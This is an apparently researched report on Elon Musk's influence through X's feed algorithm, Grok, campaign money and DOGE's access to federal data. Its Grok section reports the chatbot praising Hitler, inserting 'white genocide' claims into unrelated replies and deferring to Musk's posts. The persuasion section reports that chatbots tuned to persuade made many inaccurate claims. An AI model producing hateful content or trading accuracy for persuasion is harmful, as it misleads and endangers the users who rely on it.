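X offers two feeds. "Following" lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. "For you", the default, uses an algorithm that reorders these posts, hides some and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested how switching feeds affects people's politics. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two for about seven weeks. X took no part in the study. The final survey had 4,965 participants, of whom about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

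This amounted to two experiments. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so assigning some of them to "For you" switched the algorithm on. The rest had been using the algorithmic feed, so assigning some of them to "Following" switched the algorithm off.

| Attitude | Share among those who stayed on the chronological feed | Effect of switching the algorithm on, in percentage points (95% interval) | Effect of switching it off |
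|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

None of the switch-off effects in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero, even though about 3,750 people took part in that experiment. The switch-on results come from only about 1,200 people, so their intervals are wide, and on the first two questions the true effect could be less than one point. An index combining all the questions on policy and current news is more reliable than any single answer, and it moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21).

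Neither experiment changed party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. People's opinions about a war or a prosecution are probably easier to shift in seven weeks than an identity they have held for years. The shifts in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The algorithm may therefore have hardened opinions on one side more than it won people over from the other. The experiment could not measure votes because there was no national election that summer.

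### Why switching it off changed so little

The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in each of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal posts, 27 per cent more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. People who had just moved to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their "Following" feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it.

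This could also explain the results of an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their attitudes. The experiment could not detect an influence that had already changed whom people followed, because it only switched the algorithm off, which had no political effect when tested on X either. Many people nonetheless took it as evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on politics. Whether Facebook's algorithm ever influenced users by changing whom they followed is still unknown, because finding out would require switching it on for people who had not been using it.

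Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), overstates the experiment's results by reporting that the effects persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. No group switched to the algorithmic feed and then back during the experiment. The people who switched the algorithm off were already using it, while those who switched it on had earlier chosen to avoid it. The second group was somewhat older and better educated and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to adjust for such differences and got much the same results, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits. A strong desire for control, for example, might lead someone both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to an algorithmic one.

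The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). If the algorithm influences people mainly through the accounts they come to follow, that option protects new users much better than it protects people who have spent years on "For you".

### Re-ordering hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only one type of post in X's feed. In July and August 2024, a browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These made up about a tenth of what participants normally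 saw. For a week, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for one group and added about eleven a day for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Removing most of the hostile posts raised the average by 2.1 degrees, and adding more lowered it by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of growth in partisan hostility in the United States. They took the last measurement a day after the experiment ended, so the changes may not have lasted. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the final survey showed no significant effect on emotions.

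Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on the same kind of hostility, but the two results are compatible because X's own algorithm changed many things at once, including how much entertainment people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues concentrated on the posts most likely to cause hostility. About three-quarters of the participants in their experiment noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the changes had no detectable effect on how much people used it. A platform owner who wanted to influence politics could therefore probably make a similar adjustment without losing much advertising or attracting many complaints.

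### What the feed favours and what Musk intended

None of this shows that Musk told anyone to favour conservatives. An algorithm that promotes whatever attracts replies and reposts will favour one side if its posts provoke more of them, even if nobody at the company intends it. According to Gauthier and colleagues, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already prioritised right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) examined the feed during the 2022 midterm elections, just before his major changes. It found that the algorithm affected how partisan people's feeds were, but much less than the accounts they chose to follow.

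Two audits of X's feed around the 2024 election used artificial accounts. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 of them from early October until two weeks after the vote. Thirty followed nobody, so X chose everything they saw. Among the twenty authors these accounts saw most, right-leaning authors received 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13 per cent. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts in the weeks after the vote. An AI model decided what each account would like or follow, based on one of fourteen invented personalities. The algorithmic feed contained more right-leaning content than the chronological one, but not significantly more left-leaning content. Both audits agree with the 2023 experiment about what the feed favoured,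 but neither can show whether the tilt was deliberate or a by-product of maximising engagement.

The evidence of intent is stronger for Musk's own posts. In early 2023, his post about the Super Bowl attracted less attention than a similar one by President Joe Biden. Musk then reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his account (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024). He denied the reports but also posted a picture that seemed to joke about them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), which happened to compare algorithmic and chronological timelines at the time, found that Musk's account gained far more from the algorithm than any other account.

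Graham and Andrejevic examined whether Musk's posts received a second boost in 2024. They collected the views, reposts and likes of Musk and other prominent political accounts from January to late October. A test for sudden changes found one in Musk's figures around 13 July, the day he endorsed Trump. After that date his views rose by 138 per cent and those of the other accounts by 57 per cent, so his views grew by about half relative to theirs.

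An innocent explanation for at least part of this is that people had new reasons to look for Musk's posts. He endorsed Trump on 13 July, the day a gunman shot at Trump, and the endorsement was itself news. The researchers' method, difference in differences, assumes that without special treatment his audience would have grown in step with those of the comparison accounts. That is doubtful for someone who had just become a central figure in the campaign, though the comparison group did include Kamala Harris, who replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate soon afterwards. In a second comparison, between Republican and Democratic accounts, Republicans gained additional views but not additional reposts. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) quotes an outside researcher, Joe Bak-Coleman, who said the data made it hard to tell whether the pattern was intentional or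 "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

Ye and colleagues found that Musk topped the list of authors whom their left-leaning accounts saw less often than their politically balanced accounts did. A boost applied equally to everyone would not produce that pattern on its own, but a boost combined with ordinary personalisation might. The evidence for 2024 is therefore suggestive at best, and weaker than the evidence for 2023.

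X's published code does not settle the question either. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards through about 615,000 lines of it and found thirteen places where a working part of the system depends on something X has withheld. X withheld, among other things, the models that score each post and the real values of the thirty weights that combine their predictions. The 2023 code multiplied the score of a paying subscriber's post by four for followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, but the scoring model still received the author's subscriber status, and outsiders cannot see what effect that has.

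The 2025 code also lets Grok label each post as left, right or neutral. X's programmers say in a comment that the label is for statistics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. But X can record how many posts of each kind a user has seen, and unreleased parts of its system could use those records. To establish what Musk intended, investigators would need the settings X actually runs and the instructions he gave his staff.

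### Grok's changing instructions

The owner's wishes are easier to trace in a chatbot, because some of them are written down. A company normally gives its chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts.

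In early July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and the company apologised and withdrew the instruction. Later that month users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contested questions. xAI responded by instructing it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

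In *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, 2025), Thompson and colleagues put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. Between May and July, its answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly promised to fix the answer. The next day's version named low birth rates, one of his own causes.

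Grok's written instructions are not always partisan. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) lets the model disregard a user's demand for a partisan reply and take "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Publishing the prompts was a real improvement, but a company can also shift a model's politics through training, which leaves no such text for outsiders to read.

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares their accounts of Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signing an abortion ban. Wikipedia reports it neutrally, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The paper also reports that early studies found Grokipedia framed further to the right than Wikipedia and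 less neutral about politicians. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) asked four language models, including Grok, to judge articles about members of government. It found a bias that favoured most politicians, especially those on the economic right, but was less favourable to those with socially liberal views.

Grokipedia could influence people who never visit it. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its wording can reach users of chatbots that Musk doesn't own. Around April 2026, it stopped reviewing edits proposed by users, which removed one way for outsiders to correct it. Regulators have paid less attention to Grokipedia than to Grok's images, which the European Commission is investigating.

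### How well chatbots persuade

A large study shows what an owner might gain by making a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average conversation moved them by about 9 points, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by about 16. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

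Extra training for persuasion made AI models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. An owner of both a social network and an AI developer may therefore gain little from using people's posts to personalise political arguments. Control over the model's training, which Musk has at xAI, is more useful. But the same techniques made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so Musk's opponents could use them too.

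The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. They were most effective when they packed a conversation with factual claims. In the most persuasive setting, about 30 per cent of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Journalists or rival campaigns who tested a chatbot tuned to persuade might notice the errors, but they would have to know which questions to ask.

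Effects on the choice between candidates were smaller, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a model that argued for either Harris or Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points. Most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump, which left less room for persuasion. In all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

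These experiments probably overstate how much chatbots sway voters in ordinary use. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, while ordinary users can close the window or ask a different chatbot. A shift of a few points on a scale also changes a vote only if the person was already close to switching. If five million American voters discussed an election with the same chatbot, it changed the choice of one in a hundred, and two-fifths of those changes lasted until election day, 20,000 people would switch their votes. That would move the margin between the candidates by 40,000 votes, or about 0.03 percentage points in an election with 150 million voters. It could decide a very close state, but only if enough of those voters lived there. Neither study measured how Grok's normal answers affect its users.

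### Half a billion dollars and a lost Congress

Musk's donations are on public record, and so are the election results. It is tempting to judge the one by the other.

| Election | Musk's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President and Congress, November 2024 | About $291 million | Republicans won the presidency and both chambers |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court, April 2025 | More than $20 million, with allied groups | His candidate lost by about ten points |
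| Congress and state offices, November 2026 | About $486 million | Democrats won both chambers |

After the Wisconsin defeat, Musk said he would spend much less on politics, but he changed his mind the following year. He gave more than $276 million between July and 12 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). Published totals differ because they cover different dates and types of recipient. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) counts $445.6 million up to 14 October, including money from a nonprofit group he controls. The New York Times reached $474 million by adding state filings, according to *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The latest figure, from Bloomberg, is $486 million to super PACs, including $41 million from the last days of the campaign, as reported in Political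 Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026).

Most of the money went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Musk's America PAC, which organised visits to voters, received $216 million, and the main committee supporting Republican senators received $168 million. Musk spent more than $200 million on the Senate race in Texas. Trump had carried the state by double digits two years earlier, but Musk's candidate, Ken Paxton, lost to the Democrat James Talarico, and the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, also lost.

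Musk's money may have helped Paxton even though he lost. If Paxton would have lost by eight points without it and lost by five with it, the money moved the margin by three points without changing the result. If Trump would have won by one point in 2024 without Musk's money and won by one and a half with it, the money moved the margin by only half a point but looked decisive because he won. In either case, we can see only the final margin. Donors also choose where to spend, and Musk spent more on Texas, a race that Republicans feared losing, than on any other. A simple comparison of races could therefore wrongly suggest that donations cause defeats, much as hospitals seem dangerous if one counts only how many of their patients die.

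In 2026 the president was also unpopular, prices were high, and the country was fighting an unpopular war with Iran. Talarico's own campaign raised $64 million in the third quarter, compared with $18 million for Paxton's. Shortly before an election, a candidate's dollar buys more television time than a super PAC's, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rates. When ad spending in one race passes $500 million, another $10 million may add very little.

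There is also evidence that general-election campaigns persuade few people. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that visits, calls and mail have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose. America PAC concentrated on getting existing supporters to vote, which may work better than trying to change minds. If it had left some randomly chosen districts unvisited, the difference in turnout would have shown how much the visits increased voting.

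Some of Musk's money may have cost Republicans votes. Talarico told Texans that Musk was "trying to buy Texas", and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, attacked Abbott for accepting Musk's donations. X did not always help Musk either. After America PAC circulated a debate clip that stopped mid-sentence, users attached corrective notes to its posts about Talarico.

The result is still important evidence about elections as a democratic check. Musk, the largest donor in American history, supported the governing party and owned X, whose feed favoured conservative content at least in 2023 and 2024, but the party lost both chambers. In Przeworski's terms, Musk had not raised the incumbents' chance of winning enough to make defeat unlikely.

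### Threats to fund challengers

Donations can influence politicians without changing how people vote. In *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes the political scientist Alex Keena, who thinks money matters mainly by setting a party's agenda. A party that depends on one donor for a large part of its advertising has reason to avoid subjects he dislikes. Musk had business interests as well as political opinions. He was considering a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which Democrats had signalled they would examine closely.

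Threatening to fund a legislator's challenger can cost even less than funding one, because the donor pays nothing if the legislator gives in. The donor can therefore threaten many legislators with the same money. In many American districts one party always wins, so a legislator can lose only in the primary, where the party chooses its candidate. Few people vote in primaries and campaigns are relatively cheap, so a few million dollars for a challenger could put the legislator's seat at risk. Spending $10 million against each of 218 members, a majority of the House, would cost $2.18 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of Musk's fortune, which ABC News put at more than a trillion dollars in October 2026.

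If a threat to spend campaign money succeeded, there would be no donation to count, just as there is no open conflict when hold-up succeeds in Khomyanin and Prüfer's model. The best-known possible example is from December 2024, when Musk attacked a bipartisan government funding bill and wrote that any member of Congress who voted for it deserved to lose their seat. House leaders abandoned the bill within a day, but Trump had also come out against it by then, so the retreat cannot be credited to Musk alone.

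In the summer of 2025, Musk opposed Trump's tax and spending bill and promised that Republicans who had campaigned for lower spending and then voted for it would lose their primaries. The bill passed within days, and only five Republicans in Congress voted against it. In 2026 Musk gave nearly $200 million to the committees defending the Republican majorities in the House and Senate, and those majorities included many of the people he had threatened. Legislators may take his next threat less seriously. Mesa reports that he also gave $10 million to a group supporting Nate Morris for an open Senate seat in Kentucky, but Andy Barr won the nomination.

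These cases suggest that Musk's threats influence legislators when Trump agrees with him or stays out of the dispute, and much less when Trump opposes him, but there are too few cases to prove it. A useful test would compare legislators who have announced their retirement, and so have no primary to lose, with similar colleagues seeking re-election. If the retiring legislators voted against Musk's wishes more often after a threat than those colleagues did, the threat probably had an effect.

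Private messages would be more direct evidence. Hinojosa sued for the uncensored text of more than 1,000 pages of messages between Musk and the governor's office. A judge ruled in her favour in October 2026, but an appeals court suspended the order, and Texans voted without seeing the uncensored text.

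## DOGE and the federal government's data

From January to May 2025, Elon Musk held a government post while still controlling SpaceX, xAI and X. He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff entered the computer systems of agencies that paid, regulated or investigated his companies. Their authority came from the president, not from anything Musk owned. Bermeo's definition of backsliding covers people who hold power within democratic institutions, so it could have applied to Musk during those months.

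### DOGE's legal form and the conflict rules

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that took a technology office out of the Office of Management and Budget, renamed it the U.S. DOGE Service and made it a separate unit of the Executive Office of the President. This did not make DOGE a department, which only Congress can create. The order also created a temporary organisation, which ended on 4 July 2026, within the DOGE Service and told agency heads to form their own DOGE teams. Agencies had to give the DOGE Service full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems.

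In *Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, identified 206 DOGE staff with posts in the president's office. Some worked in several agencies, including one volunteer who also held positions at the departments of Health, Justice, Labor and the Treasury. Musk was a White House adviser and had no post in the DOGE Service, but Trump said in February 2025 that Musk led the effort. As a special government employee, Musk could work up to 130 days a year and keep his outside businesses. Steve Davis, who had run Musk's tunnelling firm, the Boring Company, had authority over hiring until Amy Gleason became acting administrator that February.

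A criminal statute bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in matters that directly affect their own finances, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. Musk's company SpaceX got about a fifth of its revenue from federal agencies, and the Office of Government Ethics told GAO that it had received no waivers requiring its review from the White House or the DOGE Service. Musk therefore had to stay out of many decisions, but outsiders can't check whether he did, because the White House gave GAO no financial disclosures. In spring 2025 the ethics office asked the White House about possible conflicts involving Musk, and it closed the matter after the White House replied that it had improved its procedures. Earlier administrations had also declined reviews of White House ethics programmes.

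### Treasury payments

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury, makes about 88 per cent of federal payments, worth more than $6 trillion in the 2025 financial year. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) describes how two DOGE employees gained access to the bureau's systems. One was an engineer who, according to news reports, had worked for SpaceX and X. From 31 January 2025 he could view, copy and print payment data. Staff also mistakenly gave him permission to change data in one system, but they corrected the error the next day, before he had opened that system.

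The other employee had "over the shoulder" access, meaning he could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show him the data. This left no log under his name, so the bureau cannot list what he saw.

The bureau had fully implemented only five of the fourteen security controls that GAO examined. The engineer never signed the rules for users or completed his security training. On 30 January, without approval, he emailed DOGE staff at another agency an unencrypted file with the names of more than 350 people and the foreign aid payments they had received. The bureau's software missed the email because it mainly checked for data leaving the government. Bureau staff discovered the email only when they examined his laptop after he resigned on 6 February.

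Two days later a federal judge in New York, citing "irreparable harm", blocked DOGE from Treasury data in a lawsuit by 19 states, according to ABC News' *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk's DOGE team from accessing sensitive taxpayer data* (2025). The court lifted some of the restrictions on 11 April. In a separate case, a Maryland judge barred DOGE from records at the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps federal employees' files. The Fourth Circuit, the region's appeals court, overturned that order in August 2025, as Sandiford (2025) reports in *Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies*. In spring 2026 the Fourth Circuit refused to rehear the case.

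The Treasury's inspector general was more reassuring in *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), finding that staff had followed the access rules for 19 of the 20 users he reviewed. The other user had received access without first getting the rules for users, which matches GAO's account of the engineer. Together, the two audits show that the normal safeguards mostly worked for ordinary users but failed for the DOGE employee with the broadest direct access. By September 2026 the bureau had still not carried out GAO's recommendations.

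### Social Security records

The Social Security Administration holds names, addresses, earnings and health information on most Americans. Unions and a retirees' group sued over DOGE's access, and Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland issued a restraining order in March 2025 and an injunction in April. According to MeriTalk, the injunction let DOGE staff see only anonymised data, and only after training and vetting. The Fourth Circuit at first kept the injunction in force. One of its judges wrote that DOGE's access had "exceeded that allowed to all but the few most experienced and trusted" employees (Bloomberg Government, *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*, 2025). The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in June.

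The courts had been relying on false information from the government, which had told them that DOGE staff lost their access by 24 March 2025 and that no private servers were connected to the agency's systems, according to Democracy Forward (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what the law professor Vladeck counts as six material misstatements. DOGE staff could still reach personal data while the restraining order was in force, and they had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved. One had e-mailed colleagues an encrypted file that seems to contain information on about 1,000 people, but the agency could not open it to check, according to *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data*, posted by Rep. Larson's office.

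Two DOGE employees had also secretly discussed matching Social Security data with state voter rolls. They were in contact with a political group that wanted to find evidence of fraud and overturn election results, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). One signed an agreement with the group, but it is unclear whether anyone ran the match. The agency referred both employees to a federal watchdog for possible illegal political activity.

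The correction also gives some support to Charles Borges, the agency's former chief data officer, who had alleged that DOGE copied Social Security data into a cloud environment without independent oversight. Whistleblowers Blog's *DOJ Court Filing Validates Social Security Whistleblower's Claims* calls this partial validation, which is fair because sharing links through Cloudflare shows poor control over the data but is not the copying that Borges described.

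On 10 April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit threw out the injunction. The majority held that, on the record Hollander had when she ruled, the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). She had ruled nine months before the correction, so the plaintiffs lost on a record that understated DOGE's access. The court nevertheless called the government's errors "alarming", according to the Alliance for Retired Americans' statement on the ruling (2026). Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that Hollander has since allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence on whether DOGE disobeyed her orders, and has refused a government request to stop that inquiry.

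### The labour board that had cases against Musk's companies

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) investigates employers accused of punishing workers who organise. Musk's companies had cases before it, and SpaceX was challenging the board's structure in court, according to NPR's *DOGE assigns staffers to work at agency* (2025). The NLRB's files would be useful to any employer facing a complaint, since they contain witness testimony, details of pending cases and competitors' business information.

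Daniel Berulis, who worked on the National Labor Relations Board's computer systems, told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE staff had arrived in March and demanded the highest level of access. He said he then saw about 10 gigabytes of data leave the network, much of it from the case system (NPR, 2025). The size of the transfer does not establish who took the data or where it went. Board officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, the day after Berulis went to Congress.

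GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covers only 16 April to 25 July 2025, so it does not settle the dispute. In that period two DOGE employees got accounts but never collected their laptops or signed in. GAO left the earlier weeks to the board's inspector general, whose investigation began in May 2025 and was still open in July 2026, according to *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted*. The main lawsuits over DOGE's access concerned other agencies, so no judge has assessed Berulis's account.

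SpaceX openly challenged the National Labor Relations Board in court, arguing that the board's structure was unconstitutional. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order halting the board's case against the company while that challenge proceeded. The ruling is a documented setback for a regulator, whereas the alleged leak to DOGE remains unproven.

### What linked records reveal

Joining datasets can reveal facts that none of them contains alone. Suppose someone removes the names from a file of labour-board witnesses but leaves each person's sex, date of birth and postcode. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. In a postcode with 8,000 residents and evenly spread birthdays, each resident shares a combination with 8,000 / 58,400 = 0.14 others on average. About 87 per cent (e^−0.14) share theirs with no one.

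An employer with the same three facts in its staff records could identify who gave most of the testimony. If it also obtained Social Security records, it could learn which witnesses depended on disability payments. The anonymised data that Hollander's injunction allowed would therefore protect people only if the agency also removed or blurred details such as birth dates and postcodes.

Linking can also produce errors that harm voters. Suppose a state has 8 million registered citizens and 800 non-citizens on its rolls. If a match against immigration records finds all 800 but wrongly flags one citizen in a thousand, officials get a list of 8,800 names, of which 8,000 belong to citizens. If they remove everyone on the list, they disenfranchise those 8,000 people, even though the match was correct for 99.9 per cent of citizens.

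The Justice Department adopted a policy of collecting states' voter data to check against immigration databases. A federal judge in Washington struck it down in 2026, ruling that the voting laws the department cited exist to protect the right to vote, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*.

### Palantir and Grok

Palantir, a software company that Musk does not own, sells tools for searching many databases together. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave it a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help select and track people for deportation. Other agencies also use its software. Critics fear a single searchable profile of every American, which Palantir denies building. A March 2025 executive order had already reduced the legal obstacles to such a profile by directing agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data.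 The agencies decide which data go into the system, but they could become dependent on Palantir if moving the data elsewhere took years.

Grok is a more direct concern because Musk controls its developer, xAI. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE staff were using a customised Grok to analyse government data. The Department of Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed its employees to use Grok. In July the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. From September civilian agencies could use Grok for eighteen months for 42 cents each.

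The fear is that xAI could keep government records or train on them. Whether it could do either depends on where the model runs and what the contract lets the company store. If the model runs on xAI's servers, the company receives whatever text officials enter, but a model on a closed government network need not send anything to the company.

### The case for giving DOGE access

An elected president is entitled to find out how agencies spend money, and career officials should not be able to veto the people he sends. The Treasury also had real problems with its payments. Its inspector general found about 560,000 payments over two months, worth some $23 billion, with obviously invalid taxpayer numbers. The bureau had never checked international payments made through its current system, which dates from 2004, against its list of people who owe the government money.

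But the inspector general found the invalid numbers by asking bureau staff to run a query, so an investigator does not need to hold the data. The $23 billion also does not measure fraud, because the auditors could not tell which payments were improper without valid numbers. DOGE's own claims are weaker, since GAO found that some of the savings DOGE advertised never happened and that nobody could substantiate others, as Robles (2026) reports in *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds*.

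None of these audits and court filings reports that federal records reached SpaceX, xAI or X. In the Treasury engineer's case, this is meaningful evidence that no such transfer occurred, because investigators examined his laptop and account logs. The evidence is much weaker where access was not logged or agencies withheld the logs. GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) covers six agencies. Four acknowledged that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but GAO could not determine how much access they had. One of the four was the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had sued Musk in January 2025 over his late disclosure of his Twitter stake.

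### Which checks worked in time

The most effective early safeguard was read-only access, which left the Treasury engineer unable to change payments except during the one-day error. The conflict-of-interest rules were also supposed to work in advance, but no outside body could confirm that Musk followed them. The courts acted within weeks, which is fast for litigation, but the New York order came after the engineer had left. The Maryland restraining order did not end DOGE's access to Social Security data, because Hollander could not enforce it against access that the government had not disclosed.

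The later checks have produced more information than correction. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that OPM had broken the law by disclosing millions of employees' records to DOGE (Trujillo, 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*). The ruling does not directly contradict the Fourth Circuit, which had decided only that the plaintiffs in its case did not qualify for an early injunction. The OPM ruling came 21 months after DOGE began work, and the judge has yet to choose a remedy. Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* reports that a proposed class action over federal employees' data is also going ahead.

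GAO can publish its findings but cannot punish anyone, and two agencies disputed its authority to investigate DOGE at all (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). From January, committees in the new Democratic Congress will be able to subpoena the withheld records, which may show whether this check has only been weakened or no longer works.

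The plaintiffs in the OPM case want the court to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE staff still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). Compliance with such an order would be hard to verify without a complete record of who copied what. Officials could easily have kept that record in January 2025 but may be unable to reconstruct it now.

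## State pressure on the owners of TikTok, Paramount and Anthropic

DOGE gave an owner power inside the government, but governments can also gain power over owners by deciding who may buy a television network or platform, who gets contracts and who gets sued. If a few people own most major media, platforms and AI companies, a president who wants to influence the press or AI has fewer people to win over or frighten. Since 2025 the Trump administration has had such power over the Ellison family, Anthropic and Musk, with very different results.

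### What the Ellisons control

Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, a database and cloud company, and owns about 40 per cent of its shares. Oracle is one of four suppliers on the Pentagon's main cloud contract and provides health-record systems for the armed forces and veterans. It owns 15 per cent of TikTok's American business. In February 2025 Ellison urged governments to combine all their data so that AI could use it. His son David runs Paramount, which owns CBS, and the family has voting control of Paramount.

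These holdings cover similar layers to Musk's, but the Ellisons' control is looser. They can choose Paramount's management but need other investors' agreement at TikTok. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI but does not own a leading AI developer.

### TikTok's new owners

A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell its American business or see the app banned from January 2025. Companies that kept hosting or distributing the app faced fines of $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Trump postponed enforcement five times, and his attorney general promised the companies they would not be punished. Oracle, which hosted TikTok's American data, therefore avoided the fines only because the president chose not to enforce the law.

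The law also let the president decide whether a sale met its requirements. The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15 per cent, ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, and other investors hold the rest. In September 2025, Trump had said that the United States would receive a fee for arranging the deal.

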